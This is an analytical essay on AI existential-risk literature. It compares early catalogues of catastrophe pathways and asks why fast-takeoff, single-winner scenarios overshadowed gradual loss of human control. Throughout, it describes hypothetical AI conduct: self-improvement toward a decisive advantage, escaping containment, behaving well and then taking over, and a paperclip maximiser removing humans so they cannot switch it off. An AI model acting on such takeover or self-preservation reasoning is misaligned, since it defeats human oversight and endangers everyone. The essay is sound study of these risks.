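# How expectations of a fast AI takeoff by one system sidelined gradual failure routes, and how those routes gained weight

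## Takeoff, decisive advantage and gradual failure: the terms of the question

Researchers who study catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI) ask how advanced AI could drive humanity to extinction or leave it permanently unable to direct its own future. Most of their answers resemble one of two scenarios.

In the first, a small team builds a program that is about as good at designing AI as the team is. Over a weekend the program improves itself, and each improvement makes the next one easier to find. By Monday it is far more capable than its builders, and it behaves well enough that they see no reason to worry. It rents computers, earns money online and pays strangers to run errands in laboratories. On Thursday it releases a weapon that nobody can counter. Rival companies and governments have no time to respond, and most have never heard of the project.

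In the second story, people lose control gradually rather than on a single day. Companies hand purchasing to AI systems, then hiring, then strategy, because companies that do so earn more than those that don't. Ministries draft laws with AI, and armies let it choose targets because a neighbour's army already does. Each step has a sensible justification, and at first people can reverse most of them. After forty years, people still vote and sit on boards, but nobody understands the economy well enough to steer it, and it has slowly stopped providing what people need.

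Most published lists of AI dangers from the 2000s and 2010s lean towards the first story. Routes like the second gained weight later. A common explanation is that the early authors expected a fast "takeoff", a transition from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it that would be too short for the rest of the world to respond. The first project would then have a large lead over its rivals, which would amount to a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to dominate the world. Whoever held that advantage, the project or the AI itself, would use it to form a singleton, a world order with one decision-maker at the top. From then on only one system's behaviour would matter, so a list of AI catastrophes would become a list of the ways one system can go wrong.

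None of these steps follows automatically from the one before.

### How fast is "fast"?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom supplied much of this vocabulary, chiefly in the 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Bostrom measures takeoff from the point when a machine reaches roughly human-level intelligence to the point when it reaches "strong superintelligence", a level vastly above that of all present humanity combined. *Superintelligence 6*, a chapter summary for an online reading group, sets out the book's three speeds. A fast takeoff lasts minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. A slow takeoff would give governments time to react and developers time to test each system before building a slightly stronger one, whereas in a takeoff lasting a few hours people could use only what they had prepared in advance. Bostrom thought a fast or moderate takeoff more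 likely than a slow one, but did not rule out a slow one.

Other writers define fast and slow differently. Cotton-Barratt and Ord, writing at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, count months as fast and years as slow, so they would call a three-year takeoff slow, while Bostrom would call it moderate. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher and a prominent advocate of continuous takeoff, proposed a test based on economic growth. Takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, lists this test alongside Bostrom's categories. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, far faster than the world economy has ever grown. Even a slow takeoff would therefore change the world very quickly, with a few years of warning before the pace increased further.

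The term "slow takeoff" therefore misleads readers who know it from Bostrom. *Davidson on takeoff speeds*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, discusses a model by the researcher Tom Davidson. In Davidson's forecast, AI goes from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years, and significantly superhuman systems follow within another year. People had called this kind of forecast "slow takeoff", though it is moderate by Bostrom's definition.

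A takeoff that is "slow" in the later sense may even finish sooner. *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* explains that AI systems start speeding up AI research early in a smooth takeoff, while in a sudden one researchers get little serious help from AI until near the end. A reader of that post suggested naming the unit of time instead, as in "a days-long takeoff" or "a years-long takeoff", which would have prevented much confusion. The explanation for the early lists needs "fast" in something close to Bostrom's sense, because its next step assumes that rivals have no time to catch up.

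### From a lead to a singleton

A lead is the gap in capability between the front-runner and the next project. *Superintelligence 7* (Katja Grace, 2014), a summary of the argument in Bostrom's book, reports that leading projects in the historical cases he examined were typically a few months to a few years ahead. A project with a six-month lead would finish a three-day takeoff long before the runner-up began its own, but if takeoff lasted thirty years, the two projects' takeoffs would overlap almost entirely.

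Whether a moderate takeoff leaves one winner depends partly on how progress is spread over the period, as well as on how long it lasts. Bostrom imagines a one-year takeoff that takes nine months to reach the "crossover", after which the system itself does most of the work of improving it, and three more months to complete the explosive climb that follows. A project six months ahead would finish while its rival was still three months short of the crossover, so even a year-long takeoff might leave one winner. Grace's summary mentions other factors that affect the gap, such as how easily ideas spread, whether governments regulate the leader or seize its winnings, and whether staying ahead becomes easier once a project is far enough in front.

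Bostrom defines a decisive strategic advantage as technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination, which is much more than a large lead. Members of the reading group applied the idea to the Spanish conquest of the Aztec and Inca empires, in which a few hundred men defeated millions. Others objected that disease and large numbers of local allies contributed much to the victories, so it is hard to say how decisive the Spaniards' own advantage was.

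In a dissent that Grace published with the summary, Christiano estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need something like a 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. That would equal ten trillion dollars of ordinary effort, which Christiano noted in the discussion would still be only a modest fraction of total output. Christiano considered such a jump conceivable but unlikely. Grace adds that AI could outperform the whole of humanity without giving anyone a decisive advantage, if different parties controlled the copies.

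A project with a decisive advantage would still have to use it to form a singleton. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy and to control the major features of its domain. This could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, a superintelligent machine or even a moral code that enforced itself everywhere. Any of these could solve global coordination problems, for instance by stopping an arms race. A decisive lead in AI is one of several ways a singleton could form, and Bostrom thought it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth would eventually form one.

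The alternative is a multipolar outcome, in which several AI systems or their owners hold power and none dominates. Bostrom did not regard this as safe. The 2005 note lists problems that a world of many independent powers might be unable to solve, including arms races and evolutionary pressures that lead gradually to a dystopia. This complicates any simple version of the explanation, because the writer most closely associated with the singleton described slow dangers involving many actors nine years before *Superintelligence*.

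If a single AI does end up in charge, the remaining questions are what it wants and whether anyone can correct it. In Bostrom's best-known illustration, a superintelligence whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible gets rid of humans because they might switch it off and because their atoms are useful. Writers who expect a single AI to take charge will list badly chosen goals and failed attempts at control in detail, and have little reason to dwell on labour markets or parliaments. This expectation lasted beyond the early lists. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper from the research organisation Forethought, describes and rejects a common "all or nothing" view, in which either people fail to align AI and lose power for good, or they succeed and the aligned AI solves their other problems.

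Much of this chain depends on speed, judging by where doubters stopped agreeing with it. Grace observed in 2014 that few people believed one AI project would dictate the future, and that doubters often disagreed with an earlier step, the claim that a single project could plausibly overtake the whole world in less than a month.

### Speed, continuity and concentration

Arguments about "fast takeoff" often fail to distinguish three properties that can vary independently. Speed is how long the transition takes. Continuity is whether progress stays close to its earlier trend or jumps far above it. Concentration is whether the gains go to one project or spread across many.

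*Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* compiles rival definitions and shows how much the choice between them matters. Its definition of continuity builds on one by Grace, who measures a discontinuity by how many years of progress at the old rate would have produced the same improvement. A takeoff is continuous if AI develops roughly as one would have predicted by extending past progress. The weakness of this definition is that it depends on which trend is extended. Technology advanced much faster in the nineteenth century than in the eighteenth, so a forecaster in 1800 who extended the eighteenth-century trend would have missed the industrial revolution.

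Continuous progress can also be very quick. The essay on Davidson's forecast compares it to the face of Mount Everest, which is steep even though its height barely changes from one millimetre to the next. A sudden breakthrough to human-level AI followed by forty years of hard work to improve it would be discontinuous but, on Bostrom's scale, slow.

The best-known early dispute, between the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson, centred on concentration. Yudkowsky expected a single system to improve itself so quickly that the world could no longer control it, a scenario known as "foom". Hanson thought it unlikely that one project, or even a small set of projects, would pull away from everyone else. But as the same compilation points out, he also argued that machine intelligence could make the world economy double in a matter of months, so it is a mistake to class his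 view as "slow takeoff", as people sometimes do.

A project can also build a large lead without a sudden jump, if it grows somewhat faster than its competitors for long enough. A reader of the post on "slow" takeoff proposed replacing the terms "smooth" and "sharp" with "concentrated" and "distributed", because people who worry about a fast takeoff often turn out to be worrying about concentrated power. This is a fair point about the early lists, at least. Speed matters to the explanation mainly because it is supposed to produce concentration, but the claim that takeoff will be fast and the claim that it will concentrate power need separate evidence.

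### Gradual failure and three kinds of neglect

A gradual failure route leads to catastrophe through many small transfers of power or accumulating harms, with no single decisive event. Gradual failure is distinct from slow takeoff, which means slow growth in AI capability, and either can happen without the other.

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) gives the fullest definition of accumulative risk. Under the "decisive" hypothesis, a superintelligent system causes an abrupt, large-scale catastrophe. Under the "accumulative" hypothesis, smaller disruptions build up and reinforce one another, making society less able to absorb shocks until some trigger causes a collapse from which it cannot recover. In Kasirzadeh's illustrative story, set in 2040, fabricated media have made rational public debate nearly impossible, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that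 existed before 2025. Networks of hijacked household devices attack power grids, while surveillance erodes trust in government. The closest comparison is climate change, in which individually trivial emissions add up to serious harm.

This account and the handover story at the start both count as gradual failure. In this account, the final event that triggers the collapse can be quite modest, because the earlier damage causes most of the collapse. In the handover story, people lose the ability to take back what they gave away, which requires no trigger and perhaps no collapse.

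Kasirzadeh writes that the conventional discussion often neglects the accumulative route. "Neglect" can mean at least three things here. A list of routes to catastrophe may leave a route out. It may include the route and describe it in a sentence or two, without anyone working out how it would lead to catastrophe. Or someone may work out the route in detail but give it little weight, by judging it improbable or by directing research effort elsewhere.

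Each meaning calls for different evidence. Reading a list of risks is enough to show that a harm is absent from it, but the same harm may be covered at length in another list. Kasirzadeh points out that writers commonly class manipulation, surveillance and job losses as "ethical" or "social" risks, separate from existential ones. Definitions can also exclude harms. Kasirzadeh quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who treats a catastrophe as a single decisive event and sets aside combinations of events that are bad in sum. This definition excludes many gradual routes before anyone asks how fast AI will improve.

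To show that a route went undeveloped, a critic has to compare the detail authors gave it with the detail they gave neighbouring routes. Low weight is the hardest of the three to establish, since few early authors attached probabilities to their entries, and a short entry might reflect a low estimate or just a lack of ideas. Kasirzadeh's complaint is fairly mild on this scale. Kasirzadeh acknowledges that a growing number of scholars do not hold the decisive view, but objects that the philosophical literature has not adequately represented or robustly defended the accumulative route.

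## What the early catalogues listed

Seven works from 2013 to 2018 come closest to a record of what researchers then thought could go wrong with advanced AI. Each is a pathway catalogue, a list of ways AI could lead to catastrophe. They can be compared by whether they include a gradual route, whether they develop it or only mention it, and whether their lists depend on a takeoff or on some AI gaining a decisive strategic advantage.

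The early lists only partly support the view that expectations of a fast takeoff explain the neglect of gradual routes. If that view were right, the lists that leave gradual routes out would be the ones that depend on a fast takeoff.

### Gradual reliance in the first survey

*Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2013) was, according to Sotala, the first comprehensive survey of the field. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that performs at or above human level across a wide variety of tasks, including new ones. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky worked and Sotala had been a researcher, published the 60-page report itself because it was too long for a journal. A journal published a version two years later.

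*Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015) opens with two separate arguments for expecting a catastrophe, and the first is that society will gradually come to rely on AI. Companies automate work because machines do it more cheaply, faster or with fewer mistakes. As narrow systems take over routine tasks, the remaining work requires more flexibility, so the incentive to build a general system grows. Once general systems exist, they can do most jobs better than people can, and they make a growing share of decisions. They may start out as obedient tools, but the more society relies on them, the harder they become to replace, even if they stop being obedient. This argument doesn't depend on a sudden jump in ability or on one system getting ahead of the rest.

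In the other, more familiar argument, AGIs suddenly become far more numerous or far more intelligent. This sudden takeoff gets three headed subsections, while a soft takeoff, slow enough for people to keep interacting with the AI as it improves, gets only a definition and a few scattered remarks. The first subsection covers a "hardware overhang", in which computers are already powerful enough when somebody finds the right software, so thousands or millions of copies can run at once. The other two cover a "speed explosion", in which machines design faster machines, and an "intelligence explosion", in which they design smarter ones.

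Sotala and Yampolskiy note that a soft takeoff might be "just as bad" as a hard one, because it would allow many AGIs to compete, and the winners might be those least burdened with goals such as respecting human values. They give no example or estimate, and end the section by wishing for solutions that would work in either kind of takeoff.

Automation gets its own subsection, but most of it argues that automation will continue. Part of the evidence is that the US Congress instructed the armed forces in 2000 to make a third of their deep-strike aircraft unmanned by 2010. The paper counts a risk as catastrophic if it could do serious damage worldwide and kill ten million people or more, but never describes how an economy run by AGIs would cause that much harm. It mentions that automation could shift wealth and power to the owners of AGIs, then sets this aside to concentrate on systems that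 behave in ways their owners did not intend.

The article's best material on gradual loss of control is among its objections to "oracle" AI, a proposed safe design that only answers questions. One example is APACHE, a program that advises doctors. As doctors come to trust it, they may start following its recommendations automatically, and challenging them may become difficult, until the program in effect dictates treatment. Officials might obey an AI's advice because obedience protects them from blame. In finance and war, where speed matters and rivals also use AI, an arms race would leave each side little choice but to hand over more control. These are reasons why people would give up control without any AI seizing it, but most of them are missing from the article's chapter on risk.

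The paper's recommendations are mixed evidence about priorities. For the medium term, it favours regulation, merging humans with machines, and three ways of restricting or weakening an AGI. For the long term, it favours teaching an AGI human values and giving it a human-like architecture, both of which are ways to design a safe system. Neither would obviously help if competition kept favouring less careful designs.

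### Bostrom's chapter on a world without a winner

Sotala and Yampolskiy wrote their survey before Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out in 2014. One of that book's fifteen chapters is about multipolar scenarios, and it takes up roughly a tenth of the main text. According to *Superintelligence 17*, a reading-group summary of the chapter, such a scenario may come about naturally or because people deliberately arrange it for safety.

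Bostrom's chapter on outcomes without a single winner gives them far more space than most catalogues did. He examines wages and unemployment, the distribution of capital, and population growth in an economy with cheap substitutes for human labour. He then asks how digital minds would live and work under heavy competition, and whether evolution in such a world would have good results. The chapter ends with ways a singleton might still form, for example by treaty.

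Most of this analysis concerns life after the machines have arrived, and part of it assumes that they arrive rapidly. It describes in detail a bad world with many powers, but it only partly covers gradual failure as defined here, because the slow handover of decisions during the transition is not its main subject.

The chapter is also separate from the book's central argument. The main thesis of *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, an argument map of the book, is that existential catastrophe is a plausible default outcome of a superintelligence explosion. One premise is that a "seed" superintelligence could bring any resources on Earth, including humans, under its control. The book's list of "malignant failure modes" is part of the same argument. An AI might satisfy its goal in a way its makers never meant, turn everything within reach into infrastructure for that goal, or mistreat conscious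 minds that it simulates. Readers who relied on that list would have found nothing about wages or competition, though both get a chapter later in the book.

### How a system becomes dangerous

Yampolskiy (2015), in *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI*, asked how a particular AI system comes to be dangerous. The answer is a matrix of timing and cause, an arrangement that researchers reused in 2024 for a far larger collection of risks. A system can become dangerous before or after deployment. The cause can be somebody's intention, a mistake, the system's surroundings, or changes that the system makes to itself. That makes eight cells, and Yampolskiy gives examples for each:

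| | On purpose | By mistake | Environment | Independently |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Before deployment** | An insider sabotages the software | Designers choose goals that clash with human values | Searchers for alien life receive a hostile AI in a signal | A seed AI develops goals of its own while improving itself |
| **After deployment** | Hackers reverse a goal, so a system meant to cure cancer maximises it | The system misunderstands a spoken command | A cosmic ray flips the bit that kept the system friendly | An AI behaves well for years, then takes over |

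Only the last column of Yampolskiy's table depends on self-improvement. Sabotage, hacking and misunderstood commands need no takeoff, and neither does the pathway that worried Yampolskiy most, deliberate malevolent design, which people could attempt with ordinary systems. The table still included no gradual route, which suggests that the expectation of takeoff doesn't fully explain why these lists left such routes out.

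Yampolskiy's catalogue barely includes a gradual failure route. Its conclusion mentions competition with human workers as "a mild type of danger". Two other remarks come close to describing a gradual route. Groups of AIs may be dangerous even when each member is safe, and artificial accountants might bring down the economy. Each takes up a sentence or less.

None of the matrix's eight cells covers a gradual handover to AI. Yampolskiy knew the argument, since he had co-written the survey that put reliance on AI first. The more likely reason for the omission is that the matrix traces how a single system acquired a defect. In a gradual handover, every system may do just what its owner bought it for, and the harm comes from many owners making the same choice.

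### A fault tree that starts with takeoff

The most formal of the catalogues does depend on takeoff. Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, modelled the risk from artificial superintelligence, meaning AI significantly more intelligent than humans in all respects. They restricted the model to one kind of scenario, with five steps:

1. People build a seed AI that can repeatedly improve its own software or hardware.
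2. The seed AI takes off, producing a succession of more intelligent AIs.
3. The takeoff results in one or more superintelligences.
4. These gain a decisive strategic advantage over humanity.
5. They use it to cause a major global catastrophe, such as human extinction.

Barrett and Baum turned this into a fault tree, a diagram that engineers use to study accidents in nuclear power plants. The accident goes at the top, the events that could cause it go below, the causes of those events go below them, and so on. Gates connect the levels. An AND gate requires everything directly beneath it to happen, and an OR gate requires at least one of the events.

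At the top of their tree is a superintelligence catastrophe, with an AND gate under it. A superintelligence must gain a decisive strategic advantage, and its actions must be unsafe. Each of these in turn needs three conditions. For a superintelligence to gain the advantage:

- superintelligence through takeoff must be possible;
- somebody must create a seed AI;
- containment must fail.

For its actions to be unsafe:

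- human attempts to give it safe goals must fail;
- the AI must not make its own goals safe, as some writers thought a sufficiently intelligent system would;
- nothing must deter it from acting on unsafe goals.

In logical form, catastrophe = (possible AND created AND uncontained) AND (humans fail AND AI does not correct itself AND undeterred). If any one of the six conditions is false, the whole expression is false. The paper gives no probabilities because Barrett and Baum thought most of the values were too uncertain to estimate without much more research.

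Below "containment fails", the tree has one branch for hard takeoff, which is too quick for people to intervene, and one for soft takeoff, which is slow enough to allow a good deal of intervention. In each, the AI can gain more hardware, better hardware or better software. Barrett and Baum suggest that people with enhanced abilities might keep pace with a soft takeoff and so prevent any unsafe AI from getting too far ahead. Step 3 also allows for several AIs. But every branch still requires decisive strategic advantage, so the tree includes slow takeoff only as a slower way to the same kind of takeover.

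Barrett and Baum's fault tree has no place for a gradual loss of control. Suppose companies, ministries and armies hand their decisions to AI systems over forty years, until nobody can take them back. If none of these systems is a self-improving seed AI, the condition "somebody must create a seed AI" is false, and so is everything above it in the tree. If a seed AI does exist but regulators or rival AIs keep every system short of dominance, the outcome counts as a success, however little control people still have, because Barrett and Baum define containment as any measure that prevents a decisive advantage. Adding detail lower down cannot change this. The tree has catch-all boxes for other kinds of seed AI and other failures of goal safety, but a gradual route would need an alternative at the very top, joined to the existing tree by an OR gate.

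Barrett and Baum assume, for the purposes of their paper, that humanity's losing control of its own destiny is not in itself a catastrophe. They call this assumption contestable and do not endorse it, but explain that much of the discussion of superintelligence effectively makes the same assumption. Under it, even a complete handover of control would count as a catastrophe only if something else terrible followed.

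Barrett and Baum acknowledge that other AI scenarios may also do great harm, and say they chose this one because scholars and the public had already given it so much attention. Their omission of gradual failure is therefore poor evidence that they thought it unlikely, though it does show how existing attention shaped later catalogues. They took their three kinds of hard takeoff and much of their list of safety measures from Sotala and Yampolskiy's survey, but their tree does not include the survey's argument from gradual reliance.

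### From a single chain to several routes

Critics often objected that arguments for AI risk depended on a long series of events all happening. This can seriously weaken an argument, since six independent conditions, each 80% likely, all hold only about 26% of the time. In 2016, Sotala replied in *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* that the risk consists of several alternative routes, any one of which would be enough. Four independent routes with a 10% chance each would give a 34% chance that at least one happens. These percentages are only illustrations, and Sotala's routes are not independent, since one can lead into another.

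Sotala listed four ways for AIs to gain a *decisive advantage*. Three are the discontinuous routes from the survey: hardware overhang, speed explosion and intelligence explosion. The fourth is a gradual shift of power to AIs, in which simple systems receive upgrades and more responsibilities until they control large parts of society. The list gives this gradual route the same standing as the other three. However, a shift of power to many systems would not clearly qualify if they could not dominate, either individually or together.

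The entry also says little about the danger, its most important subject. Its explanation of why companies automate repeats the survey almost word for word. It describes the danger only at the end of one sentence, where Sotala writes that the AI "might not remain docile forever".

Two further posts considered more than one AI. Sotala (2016), in *AI risk model*, acknowledged that the earlier posts had mostly discussed a single AI, and argued that with so much competition one group was unlikely to keep a sole lead for long. A few AIs might dominate for a while if the key insight was hard to find, if AI needed more hardware than most groups could afford, or if regulation worked. A long takeoff with open competition would produce many AIs. Developers who took extra time or accepted lower performance to give their systems good values might then lose to developers who didn't. Sotala left the case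 of a very short takeoff out of the post's diagram of these scenarios because it would have looked messy.

The other post, *Disjunctive AI scenarios* (Sotala, 2017), examined an argument by the writer Magnus Vinding against the idea of one AI racing ahead alone. In his view, intelligence matters as the ability to achieve goals, which for humans depends heavily on other people's knowledge and resources. An isolated AI would therefore do better to trade than to improve itself in private. A *community* of AIs could still outgrow humanity, because its members could trade with one another much faster than with people. J. Storrs Hall, an earlier proponent of this idea, imagined such a community growing from the equivalent of 30,000 humans to about 5 billion in a decade.

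Sotala brought these ideas together in a 2018 book chapter, *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk*, and explained the motive in a summary post, *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*. Most discussion had followed a single story in which a research group builds an AGI that becomes superintelligent, escapes and takes over the world. Concentrating on any one story made it easy to miss others.

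The chapter's main new concept is major strategic advantage, which an AI has when its technology and other strengths are great enough to threaten human society with catastrophe. Sotala uses the survey's threshold of ten million deaths, a much lower bar than complete world domination. An AI that was brilliant at designing viruses but mediocre at everything else could reach it. So could a group of AIs in a weak position, each attacking early for fear that a stronger rival will move first. Catastrophes of this size could also weaken institutions and make a later, larger failure more likely.

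With the lower threshold, the gradual route no longer has to end in domination. Sotala combines options from a table (how much advantage the AIs have, where their abilities come from, how they gain autonomy, how many there are) into four short stories, one of which is "the gradual takeover". In that story, businesses, governments and individuals hand functions to narrow AI systems. Upgrades make some of these systems general, and eventually they make all the decisions. People know that this is risky, but by then too much depends on the systems, which are also profitable and good at giving people what they want.

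The chapter also explains in much more detail than the survey why people would hand over control. A start-up with little to lose would let an AI run the business even if established companies hesitated, and its success would put pressure on them. Financial firms went on trusting algorithms with enormous sums after a software fault lost the trading firm Knight Capital $440 million in 2012. Under American law, a person can create a company with no human in charge by registering it, signing an agreement that it will act as an AI decides, and then withdrawing. Sotala warns of a "race to the bottom of human control", in which states and firms give their systems more autonomy to gain an edge over competitors.

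The story ends while people are still comfortable, though, and doesn't explain how the AIs' decisions would kill ten million people. By the chapter's definition, a handover in which nobody died would not be a catastrophe.

### Sorting by the level of AI

The broadest catalogue of the period, Turchin and Denkenberger's *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence* (2018), develops the gradual route further. It sorts several dozen scenarios by who or what causes the catastrophe and by how advanced the AI is. The levels range from narrow AI, through "young" AI that is slightly above human level and still fighting for survival, to "mature" AI that has taken over the Earth. Because many of the dangers come from narrow AI, the list as a whole does not depend on a takeoff or a decisive advantage.

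Turchin and Denkenberger describe a group of scenarios in which the human population slowly declines, people's role shrinks and human values erode. Humans could end up like an endangered species in about a hundred years. For this idea they cite an essay that the computer scientist Bill Joy published in 2000, before any of these catalogues. An automated economy might run without needing people and gradually push them out. They compare this to ecology, where the main threat to a species is often losing its niche to competitors. If human labour lost its value, people might lose their sense of worth, or live on a basic income and turn to addictive products made by AI. Low birth rates and shorter lives would then reduce the population.

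This entry follows the gradual route all the way to a catastrophe, but it has only three sentences on the automated economy. It also conflicts with the paper's definitions, which count only human extinction or the end of civilisation. The paper excludes technological unemployment and the distortion of human values from discussion at the outset, yet both appear later, and technological unemployment is even in the main table.

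They also explicitly link these scenarios to takeoff, writing that the slow decline could happen if superintelligence never appears or if its appearance is not revolutionary. In their baseline timeline, which follows Bostrom and Yudkowsky, one AI starts to improve itself, pulls far ahead and becomes a singleton, so the slow decline would never have time to happen.

Their clearest statement about neglect is that wars between AIs seemed under-explored because most people in AI safety assumed a hard takeoff that would leave only one AI. They doubted that assumption. If about 100 teams were working on AGI and all would succeed within two years of one another, they estimated, successes would typically be about seven days apart, perhaps too short a gap for the first AI to secure its lead. The figures are rough guesses, but the remark is a 2018 account of hard-takeoff expectations turning attention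 away from at least one kind of scenario with many AIs. It is weaker evidence that gradual routes were neglected, since a war between superintelligences could be over quickly.

### Which kind of neglect the record supports

| Catalogue | Does a gradual route appear? | How far do the authors develop it? | Does the list require takeoff or decisive advantage? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sotala and Yampolskiy, survey (2013, 2015) | Yes, as the first of two arguments | They explain the growing reliance on AI, but not how it ends in catastrophe | No |
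| Bostrom, *Superintelligence* (2014) | Partly, in the multipolar chapter | In detail for life after the transition, less for the handover itself | The central argument does; the multipolar chapter does not |
| Yampolskiy, matrix (2015) | Barely; unemployment is a "mild" danger | No | No |
| Barrett and Baum, fault tree (2016) | No | No | Both, though the takeoff may be slow |
| Sotala, list of four routes (2016) | Yes, as one of four | Briefly, with text from the survey | Decisive advantage, but not takeoff |
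| Sotala, chapter (2018) | Yes, with its own story | Well for the handover, little for the harm | No; major strategic advantage is enough |
| Turchin and Denkenberger, classification (2018) | Yes, in several versions | As far as catastrophe, but in a few sentences each | No, though the baseline timeline has both |

Outright omission has the least support of the three possible meanings of neglect. Only the fault tree leaves out gradual routes entirely, and Barrett and Baum said they were modelling one kind of scenario. Yampolskiy's matrix comes close to omitting them.

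Sotala made a similar point in 2021, in reply to an online essay on failures that involve many AI systems. The essay had credited some earlier thinking along the same lines, and Sotala added two examples. The 2018 chapter describes AIs that trade among themselves and competitive pressure to give up control, and page 18 of the 2015 survey describes an arms race to hand control to AI. Both examples show that the idea of gradual loss of control predates the 2020s. That work may have been easy to overlook, since the survey passage is part of a discussion of question-answering machines.

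The catalogues give much stronger support to the charge that gradual routes went undeveloped. They explained fairly well why people would hand over decisions, and Sotala's explanation improved considerably between 2015 and 2018, but they rarely explained how the handover would become a catastrophe. The fast routes also had gaps, but they included named mechanisms, an account of what the AI would want, and a definite ending. Bostrom's chapter is the main exception among the gradual accounts, since it works out a competitive world at length.

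Researchers plausibly gave gradual failure routes little weight, but this is harder to establish. Barrett and Baum assigned no probabilities, and Turchin and Denkenberger left the relative likelihood of their scenarios to future work. The best evidence is how these writers described their field. Sotala called a single AI escaping and taking over the "classic" scenario and thought it dominated discussion. Turchin and Denkenberger complained of "orphaned" risks, which had appeared in the literature but dropped out of current debate, and suspected that fashion and quarrels between groups of researchers were to blame. All three were arguing for a wider view and had some reason to overstate how narrow the existing one was.

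The seven works are also less independent than they look in a table. Sotala wrote or co-wrote three of them and Yampolskiy two. Barrett and Baum thank Sotala, Yampolskiy and Yudkowsky for comments. Yampolskiy thanks Barrett, Baum and Turchin, and Turchin and Denkenberger thank Yampolskiy and Baum. Three of the four catalogues with a clear gradual route come from Sotala, so the idea may appear regularly in large part because of one author.

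The table gives mixed support for the takeoff explanation. The fault tree fits it well, because the tree required both a takeoff and a decisive advantage, which excluded the gradual route by definition. Sotala's 2016 list also required a decisive advantage, but it included a gradual way to get one. Yampolskiy's matrix required neither, yet it had almost no gradual route because it focused on faults inside a single system.

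## Why early authors expected a fast takeoff won by one system

Bostrom's central argument and Barrett and Baum's fault tree both describe a system that improves itself and then dominates the world. Two claims make this picture plausible: that machines that can design machines will improve very quickly, and that a project with a small head start will therefore leave everyone else far behind. Critics had raised detailed objections to both claims by 2014, before most of the early catalogues appeared.

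### Machines that design machines

The statistician I. J. Good made the original argument in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one such activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good thought this would "unquestionably" lead to an intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky (2013) notes in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* that many people have since questioned this conclusion.

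Good's reasoning doesn't establish how fast the machines improve or where the process stops. If each new machine added only half as much ability as the last one did, the total improvement (1 + ½ + ¼ + …) would never exceed twice the first gain. The philosopher David Chalmers called the missing assumption the "proportionality thesis", the thesis that a given increase in a designer's intelligence produces an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design. Yudkowsky called the unknown quantity "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much extra thinking ability an AI gains by using its existing ability to get better software or more hardware.

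To show why the size of these returns matters, Yudkowsky describes the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi started up in Chicago in 1942. In a chain reaction, k is the average number of new neutrons each neutron produces. The reaction dies out if k is below 1 and grows exponentially if k is above 1. Fermi's reactor had a k of 1.0006, and its output doubled every two minutes. It grew that slowly because about 0.6% of the neutrons emerge after a delay, and the reaction could not sustain itself without them. Growth depends on how long each round takes as well as how much it adds, so if the neutrons released immediately had given a k of 1.0006 on their own, output would have doubled every tenth of a second.

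Yudkowsky applies k loosely to AI. If k is below 1, progress dies out. For example, an AI that puts w units of work into improving itself might get back only log(w), then log(w + log(w)) when it reinvests the gain. With w = 1,000 and natural logarithms, the sequence runs 6.908, 6.915, 6.915, so reinvesting adds almost nothing. If k is slightly above 1, AI speeds up the whole economy, but no single AI matters much beside seven billion people, a view Yudkowsky roughly attributes to Hanson. If k is far above 1 and each round is short, one system can get far ahead by rewriting its software or renting more computers.

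Yudkowsky expected an intelligence explosion, partly because of human evolution. Going from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as going from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so intelligence does not seem to have become much harder to improve as it increased. People then invented farming, science and computers without being able to redesign their own brains, whereas an AI could use its inventions to improve its own mind. Yudkowsky also thought intelligence could go well beyond the human level, since people write software with brains that evolved to make bows and arrows.

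An AI would have reason to prefer improvements that take effect quickly. An improvement that multiplies ability by 1.001 every hour beats one that multiplies it by 100 every year, because the hourly gain compounds to a factor of more than 6,000 over a year. The AI would therefore work on its own code before waiting for someone to build a chip factory.

The evolutionary evidence is thin. It comes from a single line of descent, and Yudkowsky acknowledges that a problem can be hard for natural selection and easy for engineers, or the reverse. He also did not claim to know how long an AI would take to reach superintelligence, and allowed for anywhere from seconds to years. But he expected that a self-improving AI would either stall without outside help or break through into rapid growth, and that few systems would spend long in between.

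Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues (2010) had made a shorter and more cautious case in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that better AIs would speed up progress because they are better at AI research, but would also slow it by using up the easiest improvements first. On balance they expected progress to be fast, partly because they thought software was holding AI back. If so, there might already be a hardware overhang, like the one in Sotala and Yampolskiy's later survey, when the first capable program appeared.

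### One formula, two growth curves

Bostrom expressed the same competing pressures as a formula, which *Superintelligence 6* gives as follows:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Bostrom argued that the speed of a takeoff depends on optimization power, the effort that goes into improving a system, and recalcitrance, how hard the system is to improve. He thought human organisations had high recalcitrance, because enormous effort makes the world only a couple of percent more productive each year. AI might be much easier to improve, because researchers might need only one last insight, a project could buy more computers, and a machine that could read might absorb everything on the internet. Effort would also grow as human-level AI attracted investment, and after a point Bostrom called the crossover, the system would do most of the work of improving itself.

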